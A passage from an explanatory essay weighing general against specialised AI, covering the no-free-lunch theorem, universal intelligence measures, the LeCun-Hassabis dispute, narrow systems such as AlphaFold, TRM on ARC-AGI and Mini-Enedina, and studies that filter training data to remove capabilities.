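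Wolpert accepts this. He says that nobody should read the theorem as a claim that all problems are equally likely, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it will meet. But he adds that uneven likelihoods alone don't favour any algorithm. In a world where the third mushroom always differs from the second, the likelihoods are just as uneven, but the opposite rule wins every time. When Wolpert averages over all possible ways of making problems more or less likely, the algorithms again perform equally well. To prefer one of them, we need to know what kind of structure the real problems have.

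One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, the usual way researchers choose between learning algorithms. They hide part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the hidden part. Wolpert describes a scientist who keeps the worst one instead, and who does equally well over all possible problems. He finds it hard to imagine any scientist working that way, but says the preference for the best algorithm depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has formalised.

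The theorem therefore gives specialists no advantage, because a method designed for one field also does no better than chance across all possible problems. A method does better when it fits the problems it is used on, and a broad method may fit a broad range of the problems that people actually have.

### Simplicity as shared structure

Real problems may tend to have simple structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that people often use the theorem to argue for concentrating on specific domains. They instead propose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Wolpert replies that this is just an assumption about which problems are likely, and so is consistent with his theorem. He is right about the logic, but whether the assumption is true remains a factual question.

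Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to answer it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long series of coin tosses almost never has a description much shorter than itself. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). A problem chosen at random from all possible problems, with each equally likely, is therefore almost certainly noise, and no method can learn it.

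Goldblum and colleagues checked whether real data are different by using trained networks to compress the labels in real data sets. Suppose a data set has 10,000 yes/no labels, which take 10,000 bits to store directly. If a model predicts them with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its predictions make it possible to store the labels in about 4,700 bits. If the model fits into 2,000 bits, the total is about 6,700, so the labels have a pattern. The researchers greatly compressed the labels in most of their tables of data and in collections of labelled photographs.

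They also trained networks designed for images on tables, such as records of airline delays, by rearranging the data into small pictures with one column of the table per pixel. The pictures had no meaningful shapes, but the networks still learned from them. The researchers proved guarantees about the networks' accuracy on new data, and these guarantees accounted for most of the networks' performance. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones. Even untrained networks of the same type gave somewhat higher probability to simpler sequences.

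This is good evidence that one learning method can suit many fields, but it does not show that one trained model should do the work in all of them. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on separate data sets, and a company could use the same general method to make a hundred specialised models. Their results leave open whether a model trained only on mammograms reads them better than a model trained on everything.

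### Measuring intelligence over all environments

The same preference for simplicity is part of a well-known attempt to define general intelligence mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with new observations and rewards. A game of chess or a maze can be an environment. Their formula is:

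Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

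Legg and Hutter apply this to the chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose that a very simple environment takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 30 (invented figures, and far too low for chess). Perfect chess then adds about a billionth to the score. An agent that earns only 0.1 in the simple environment gains about 0.003, more than three million times as much. Deep Blue therefore ranks below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result. They point out that Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

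An agent's score depends on the choice of environments and their weights. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the same formula also works for a restricted set of environments, and that Deep Blue would do very well in a set made up only of chess games. Under the formula's original weights, an idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, so in theory there is a single best general learner. But no real computer could run AIXI exactly, or exactly calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which the weights are based on. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure defines one idea of general intelligence precisely, but it cannot be used to determine whether generalists beat specialists at useful work.

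### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 there was a public argument about the difference between general and universal intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He said people do badly at chess because they lack the memory to explore many possible lines of play.

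Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which can in principle learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

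In the February 2026 paper that proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it were, they say, with finite time and memory it could solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They believe people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

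Both sides rely on standards that are too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop can compute anything any other computer can, so by that standard nearly every computer is general. Counting all possible problems, on the other hand, makes every finite system look narrow. There are about 2 × 10^90 ways to label 300 pictures yes or no, but nearly all of them look random, so failing to learn them does no harm.

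Hassabis's remark about chess and aircraft is stronger, because it is about what people have learned with real brains in limited time. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved. If that range includes calculus and aircraft design, it is very wide, and we learn little about what humans can do by calling them specialised.

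### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper's wider argument has four premises and a recommendation.

1. Humans are specialised. Evolution made them good at what mattered for survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, while for computers it is the other way round. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox.
2. Finite resources favour focus. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add an argument about energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none.
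3. Tasks can compete inside one network. Training on one may then harm performance on another, an effect called negative transfer.
4. Competition rewards focus. Species that are finely adapted to one way of life tend to do better there than species that can live anywhere, and in a market customers drop products that do their job badly. The paper's example from AI is AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures.
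5. The field should therefore give up the goal of general intelligence and aim for fast adaptation to useful tasks.

They formally define this alternative as an intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria.

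Goldfeder and colleagues say this is closest to a definition that François Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience and how hard it was to generalise. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object to his use of the word "general" for human intelligence and to his advice to measure AI against people.

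In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. This might seem to favour general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's observation but distinguish knowledge of a field from concentration on it. As computing power grows, they say, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structures, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

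The distinction is sound, because Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, and a very general learning method can produce a very narrow system. But this shows only that the bitter lesson is compatible with specialisation. The further claim that a system gains from working on proteins alone depends on the second and third premises.

The no-free-lunch theorem adds little to the second premise. Wolpert and Macready count how many points an algorithm tests and exclude measures such as running time, so the theorem would hold even with unlimited energy. The energy argument therefore needs separate support. It works for infinitely many tasks, but buyers need only a finite number done, and many of those require some of the same skills.

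Suppose each of ten office tasks needs 90 units of training to understand English and 10 units specific to that task. Ten separate systems need 1,000 units in total, while one system for all ten needs 190 because it learns English only once. A customer with only one of these tasks would still do better with a specialist, which needs 100 units.

### When tasks help or harm each other

Negative transfer is a better argument, because it describes something that can go wrong during training. If a parameter should rise for one task and fall for another, training on each task undoes part of the training on the other. In a network with few parameters, the result may be a compromise that suits neither task. Goldfeder and colleagues, who cite a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder, also say that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. So we need to know which effect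 is larger.

For example, a firm might want to estimate the average delivery time in two towns. The true averages are 30 and 31 minutes, and delivery times in each town have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A specialised program estimates each town's average from that town's records alone. A shared program pools the records and uses one estimate for both towns. The table gives each program's expected squared error for either town.

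| Deliveries recorded in each town | Separate estimates | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

With 10 records per town, chance variation is the main problem, and pooling reduces it by doubling the data. With 200, chance matters much less than the real difference between the towns, which the pooled estimate ignores. In general, pooling is more accurate when *D*² < 2*s*²/*n*, where *D* is the difference between the true averages, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of records per town. Sharing data across tasks helps when the tasks are similar or data are scarce; otherwise, separate training is better.

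However, the firm can instead keep a separate estimate for each town and pull the two towards each other, strongly when there are few records and weakly when there are many. With the right amount of pull, this does at least as well as both of the other programs. Goldblum and colleagues recommend something similar for learning in general, a flexible model with a penalty that favours simple solutions, and they found that such models could handle both small and large data sets. Similarly, a large network can share parameters where tasks agree and use different ones where they conflict. Designers may therefore be able to reduce negative transfer, and it doesn't put a fixed limit on what one model can do. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in real models.

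Goldfeder and colleagues partly anticipate this. Some large models send each input to only a few of many groups of parameters, which they treat as specialisation inside the model. They predict that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it has developed specialisation internally. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because the combined system's failure would support specialisation, while its success could be attributed to specialised parts. Thesis (c) depends more on whether one system can lead in both tasks than on whether it uses the same parameters for them.

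The paper's remaining arguments have similar limits. It argues that planning can become impossibly slow in the worst case, and that an agent can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. But the worst cases may not need solving, and a general agent could also recognise and use the structure in an easy problem. The comparison with species shows that specialisation is often an advantage in nature. But an animal has only one body and cannot add brain when it takes on a new task, whereas engineers can enlarge a model if they pay for it.

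### Whether an adaptable system is a general one

The system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend looks much like a generalist, since it would have a wider range than any existing specialist if it could learn to beat people at any task they can do. They sort definitions of AGI partly by whether a system can already do its tasks or can learn to do them. Their own definition is of the second kind, so the wide range they want is in what a system can learn.

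In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter made a similar point about earlier remarks by LeCun, who denies that AGI exists but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". The commenter thought this would meet most people's definition of AGI. On that reading, LeCun objects mainly to the word. But his prediction is about machines in general, so it could come true through many different systems, none of which is best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer that route. They reject the idea of a single model or architecture for all purposes and would combine strong specialists into larger systems where necessary.

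However, a single system could meet the paper's definition. Suppose one adaptable system learns law, then chemistry, then engineering, reaches a superhuman level in each and keeps what it has learned. After enough subjects, it would fit the usual description of a superintelligence, and the paper would have described a way to build one. If the system instead forgets law when it learns chemistry, it remains a specialist that changes fields, and anyone who wants both skills at once needs two copies. The proposed measure, speed of learning, cannot distinguish these two systems because it doesn't include how much of the old skill each one retains.

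## Training a narrow system from scratch

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues present it as a success of specialisation. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the test shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. AlphaFold 2 can't read a sentence or recognise a cat, and nobody had to remove those abilities, because nothing in its training could have produced them.

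AlphaFold therefore supports thesis (b), that engineers can choose which abilities a machine has and which it lacks. They can do this by choosing the data, the form of the input and output, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) and the training objective.

### What makes AlphaFold narrow

A narrow system's abilities come mostly from its training data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had spent decades filling, and on large collections of protein sequences with unknown shapes. Like mammograms, these data contain no English, so AlphaFold 2 could not learn the language from them.

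The input and output formats also restrict what a system can do. AlphaFold 2 receives the order of the amino acids in one protein, similar sequences from other organisms and any known shapes of related proteins. It returns a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. It cannot take in a question about history or produce an answer to one. A language model is far less restricted, because people can write down almost any task as text.

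AlphaFold 2's architecture contains assumptions about geometry. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and it updates each entry using the entries that link those two amino acids to a third. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, and the updates help keep the network's predictions consistent with this rule. Another part of the network places the amino acids in space in a way that doesn't depend on how the whole protein is rotated.

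Such assumptions help a network learn from limited data, but they aren't the reason it stays narrow. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It kept a version of the pair table but replaced the special part that places the amino acids with a more generic method, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, much as image generators do.

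The training objective is the measure of error that training reduces. For AlphaFold 2, it is mainly the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. A secondary objective is to fill in hidden amino acids in related sequences, as some language models learn by filling in hidden words. This type of objective can produce a protein model or a language model, depending on the data.

There is no well-documented case of a general language model matching AlphaFold 3 by working out the atomic positions itself. AlphaFold 3's closest published rivals, such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1, are also specialised systems for molecules. An assistant built on a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, but AlphaFold then makes the prediction. The lack of an example doesn't prove that a general model could never learn the task, since companies have little reason to teach a chatbot to write out thousands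 of coordinates when a good program already does this.

### A puzzle solver without language

The original claim describes a machine that recognises visual patterns very well but has no language. AlphaFold resembles it only loosely, because no person can work out by eye how a protein folds. The closest match is a solver for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet first published in 2019.

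Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. The puzzles rely on ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private test puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) is harder, but at least two members of the public solved each of its test puzzles.

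*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition. TRM receives one grid, with each cell's colour as a symbol, and a code that identifies the puzzle. It learns the puzzle's rule from example pairs during training, so the input doesn't include them. The training data contain the example pairs of the test puzzles but not the answers to the test grids. Training adjusts each puzzle's code along with the network.

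A few hundred puzzles are very little data for a neural network, so Jolicoeur-Martineau added 160 puzzles from a related collection and made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or reflecting the grids, and shifting the patterns.

TRM then improves its answer in small steps. It works with three sets of numbers: *x* for the question, *y* for the current answer and *z* for notes that are not themselves an answer. In the paper's standard setting, the procedure is:

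1. Calculate new notes *z* from *x*, *y* and the old *z*. Do this six times.
2. Calculate a new answer *y* from the old *y* and the notes.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in all. This makes one round of improvement.
4. Carry *y* and *z* over into the next round, for up to 16 rounds.

A single two-layer network does all of this. Each round uses it 21 times, so 16 rounds use it 336 times. During training, the computer compares *y* with the right answer after every round and adjusts the network. The network therefore learns to improve a poor answer and doesn't have to get everything right at once.

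The network has about 7 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek R1. Training took around three days on four of Nvidia's H100 processors. TRM solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The same paper lists 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1, 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66.7% and 16.0% for xAI's Grok 4, a general model that did better than TRM.

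TRM's small size was an advantage. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained versions of it on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. A network with two layers solved 87.4% of new puzzles, while one with four layers solved 79.5%. The four-layer network made half as many note updates, to keep the total calculation similar. With so few examples, the larger network fitted the training puzzles too closely.

### What TRM depends on and cannot do

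Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM to find out where its score came from. The usual procedure gives TRM 1,000 altered versions of each test grid and takes the most common answer. TRM solved 40% of the puzzles with this vote and 29.25% with a single attempt on the original grid. Recursion, the repeated refinement that gives TRM its name, added only about two points in the finished model, which already scored 38.25% after the first step.

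They also replaced each puzzle's code with a blank or a random one, and the score fell to zero. The code is TRM's only information about which rule to apply, so TRM can't solve a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's example pairs. A person or a large language model can look at the examples and answer without that training.

It also makes the figure of 7 million parameters somewhat misleading. Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own code of 512 numbers, so with 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the codes could contain nearly half a billion numbers. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that a substantial part of what TRM has learned may be in the codes rather than in the small network.

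TRM has no language, so it cannot explain its answers or follow a written instruction. It gives a single answer to each input, even when several would be correct. It isn't a general solver of visual puzzles either. The version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test. A version with a different way of combining information across the grid solved 85.3% of the mazes, but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. TRM also receives each puzzle as a table of colours, and could do nothing with a photograph of it.

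Even so, it comes close to the machine described in the claim. It finds and applies abstract visual rules, a skill many people would count as intelligence, without any language or knowledge of people. Thesis (a), that a machine can have one ability without another, holds for this pair of abilities.

### Small solvers and general models on the same puzzles

Other small networks trained from scratch can also solve some ARC-AGI puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a network he trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in the 2025 competition, has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle, with no other training data. According to Chollet and colleagues, it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

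*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged TRM's answer and notes into one set of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly. The network reads its answer from the slow ones. This raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3%. The paper also cites scores of 53.8% and 16.0% on a single attempt for the Universal Reasoning Model, a larger relative of TRM.

General models have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2.

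| System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | trained on one puzzle at a time | 4% |
| TRM (2025) | small network trained from scratch | 7.8% |
| Simpler TRM (2026) | small network trained from scratch | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | general model | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | general model | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | general model | 77.1% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and put the model's cost at $2.20 per puzzle. Google announced the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released the model. The comparison is approximate because the small networks' scores are for public puzzles, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on unpublished ones. But differences between the sets are unlikely to explain a gap between 8% and 77%. When TRM appeared in October 2025, it scored higher than many general models,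 but within about four months the best general models scored far higher than TRM.

The general models' scores may partly reflect knowledge of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues think that these models reason well mainly in areas their training data cover, and that this creates new ways for such knowledge to leak into the results. The first two versions of ARC-AGI have been public long enough to make this plausible. However, TRM also gets a great deal of preparation, because it trains directly on the example pairs of its test puzzles.

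ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, is harder to prepare for because a system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out the goal of each one itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that general model with the organisation's standard software for connecting a model to the test. The model scored 99.9% with software that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. TRM, as published, could not take this test because it turns one grid into another and has no way to choose an action.

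The specialists still run faster. Roye-Azar and colleagues compared TRM with Llama 3 8B, a general language model that they had fine-tuned on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. TRM took about 32 milliseconds per grid, while Llama took more than four seconds. Llama also solved only about 2% of the puzzles, but the researchers deliberately kept its training simple and say that language models can do far better.

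### A language model for one kind of engineering problem

TRM does not use language, but other narrow systems do. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model that works only on the bending and strength of machine shafts. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory of autism in which attention concentrates on a few interests. The paper applies it to models designed to give up breadth for precision and reliability in one field.

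Mini-Enedina has 37.5 million parameters. Its narrowness comes almost entirely from its data, because its architecture is ordinary for a language model. The training set was 60,000 artificial problems in Portuguese, with program code and worked solutions. Conventional software calculated the answers and checked them against physical laws. The problems had three levels of difficulty, from simple bending to metal fatigue, and training began with mostly easy ones.

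The team then tested the model on 6,000 problems kept out of training. Every answer passed the automatic checks of its structure and numbers. On the simplest level, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next piece of text, was 1.08. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 1.08 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 93%. On the hardest level, where answers were very long, the model ended only 85% of them properly.

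These results show that a small model can learn a narrow technical language from scratch, but they are much weaker evidence that it does engineering well. As Leitão Filho and colleagues point out, much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict and lowers the perplexity. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so they can't show how the model would handle a question in an engineer's own words. No engineer assessed the answers. Conventional software produced the correct answers for all the problems, so a user with a well-specified problem could run that software instead.

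The paper also claims that the model performs so well *because* its capacity is concentrated on one subject, but the experiment does not test this. The team did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model, or with a model of the same size trained first on ordinary text and then on the same 60,000 problems. They call the second comparison a priority for future work. The paper bases its claim partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not by itself show that specialists have an advantage.

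Outside its field, Mini-Enedina repeats itself and produces nonsense. Leitão Filho and colleagues consider this useful because users will notice at once that something is wrong, whereas a general model may give a false answer in fluent prose. Their argument is reasonable for questions about history or literature. A question about a slightly different kind of beam is more dangerous, since the model might produce a well-formatted answer to the wrong problem. The researchers would prefer a model that recognises such questions and refuses them, but they have not built one.

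### A task that narrow training cannot teach

Narrow data can also make a narrow task harder to learn. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with an artificial task based on parity (whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even).

In a small version of the task, each example has two switches and four data bits. The first switch selects the first two data bits and the second switch selects the last two. The right answer is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

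| Switches | Data bits | Selected bits | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows are simple subtasks, and the third combines them. The network receives only the switches, the data bits and the right answer, and has to learn which bits belong to which switch.

The experiment used four switches and 64 data bits. Each switch selected four bits, so the combination of all four switches depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four single-switch subtasks and the combination, so only a fifth of the examples were of the combination. Of these networks, 27 learned the combination within two billion examples, and most of the 27 needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the combination alone, and none had learned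 it after two billion examples.

Parity is hard to learn directly because changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that uses 15 of them and ignores the last does no better than a coin toss. Training works by small improvements, and there are almost none to find until the network uses all 16 bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. A subtask involves only four bits, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways, so a network can learn it far more easily. Once the network has learned all four subtasks, it only has to take the parity of their four answers.

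Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network calculates the four intermediate answers and the second combines them. Networks with two layers did learn faster and more often than networks with one. Of the one-layer networks, 19 out of 40 succeeded. But even these did better with mixed training than when trained on the combination alone, so the suggested division of work between layers cannot be the whole explanation.

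They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. In most real tasks, a partial solution also improves performance. A network that recognises only the ears of cats will do better than chance at finding cats in photographs, and training can build on that.

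The "broad" training in this experiment was also not very broad. It added only the four components of the target task, and all of it was still parity. The result supports teaching a specialist the easier skills that its job requires, as the makers of Mini-Enedina did with simple bending problems, but not teaching it unrelated ones. Engineers have to identify the easier skills, though, and for a task such as writing software the list might be very long. Training on everything is attractive partly because nobody has to draw up that list. Michaud and colleagues therefore went on to study how to cut a narrow system out of a broad one.

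### Whether training in one field helps in another

If skills from distant fields help each other, a specialist system trained only on its own field will miss that help. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained from scratch with and without computer code in their data. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8% relative to text alone, and knowledge of the world by about 4%. Performance on code rose twelvefold. Code seems to help with other skills, but much less than it helps with programming.

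Later studies trained existing general models further in one field, which is close to the test that could separate the "deep" and "contingent" readings of the general factor. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 reasoning-tuned models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields.

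They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost abilities in other fields. When it learned by reinforcement, producing its own attempts and having the successful ones strengthened, its gains spread much more widely. The effect on other abilities therefore depended on how the model learned, which doesn't fit either reading neatly. If one underlying ability governed everything, better mathematics should have helped in other fields under both methods, and if all abilities were separate, it should have helped under neither.

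*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when the extra training was in other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only with training in the same field. The paper's explanation is that general models have already been trained on a great deal of text about the first three subjects, so reinforcement learning in any field can draw out that knowledge.

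This agrees with the view of Chollet and colleagues that current AI systems' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. It also limits what the later studies can show about training from scratch, because their models were already trained on a large part of the internet, and a new network has no such knowledge to draw out. The evidence so far suggests that training on one field gives modest and uneven help with others. A system trained on only one field misses some of that help, but the loss may be small when the field has plenty of data.

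### When a specialist can learn alone

The most basic requirement is enough examples from the field itself, with correct answers. For AlphaFold, the answers came from decades of laboratory work, and for Mini-Enedina, from software that calculates them. TRM had only a few hundred puzzles, but its maker could create more from them because rotating a grid or swapping its colours leaves the puzzle essentially the same. This method does not work in every field, since a legal contract, for example, would be useless if rearranged.

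The input also has to contain most of what the task depends on. An amino-acid sequence and its relatives contain a lot of information about a protein's shape, and a mammogram contains the visible signs of a tumour. But a patient's letter to a hospital may mention a bus strike, a mother-in-law or a football match, and a reply that misses why these matter could be useless. A system that answers such letters needs knowledge from outside medicine, so it has to learn from much broader text even though its job is narrow.

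A narrow system must be able to learn its task in small steps. Either partial success must already reduce the error, as it does in image recognition, or the training data must include examples of the easier skills on which the final one depends. The cases the system handles in use also need to resemble those in its training, because a system that has never learned anything else has little other knowledge to apply to unfamiliar cases.

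Recognising visual patterns can meet all of these conditions, so engineers could build the machine in the original claim. Separating language from social understanding is harder because so much ordinary text is about people, but engineers can choose text that rarely mentions them. Mini-Enedina probably contains no knowledge of jealousy or embarrassment, but its language is limited to the subject of bending shafts.

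## Making a general model narrower

Mini-Enedina is unusual, because most specialised language models began as general ones. Michaud and colleagues point out that the best models for mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. A company that wants only the programming might try to remove the rest to cut computing costs or make the system safer. If this works, thesis (b) holds even for skills that nobody knows how to teach in isolation, because engineers could train a model on everything and then choose what to keep.

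Engineers can intervene early, so that the model either never acquires an unwanted ability or stores it in a part they can remove. They can also start with a finished model and cut it down, train it further, or train a smaller model to imitate it.

### Leaving data out of training

Data filtering is the simplest method. Engineers take the training data for a general model, delete everything about one subject and train a new model on what is left. The new model is the usual size but has a gap in its knowledge. Each different gap needs its own training run, and the method works less well the more relevant text the engineers miss.

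In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured success with questions about related but harmless facts. A program searched every document for terms from a list and set aside those that contained at least two. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents set aside from the last phase of training and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

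When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did about as well as chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but these are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, and the models also resisted a long course of training on the removed subject itself. But they were well below the best models of their size to begin with, so the study can't show how much filtering would weaken a leading model.

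The filtered models still answered well when a passage containing the answer came before the question. Filtering had removed their knowledge of a subject but not their ability to read about it and draw conclusions, so they were less specialised than their test scores suggest.

Deleting whole documents is crude because an otherwise useful text may contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered out medical content token by token. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They either hid the medical tokens from the model or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

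They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they were meant to keep, and no worse at other sciences or the humanities. With the medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about one thirtieth.

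Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This may be because a small model improves on medical text mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that and gains more from the medical content.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. After a little extra training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. This is close to what Mini-Enedina's makers wanted, a specialist that recognises questions outside its field. Within medicine, however, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

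Engineers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that deliberately increased the model's error on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on filtered data.

Some makers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2 exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and those for ESM3-open exclude many viral proteins. The paper describes the durability of these gaps as untested.

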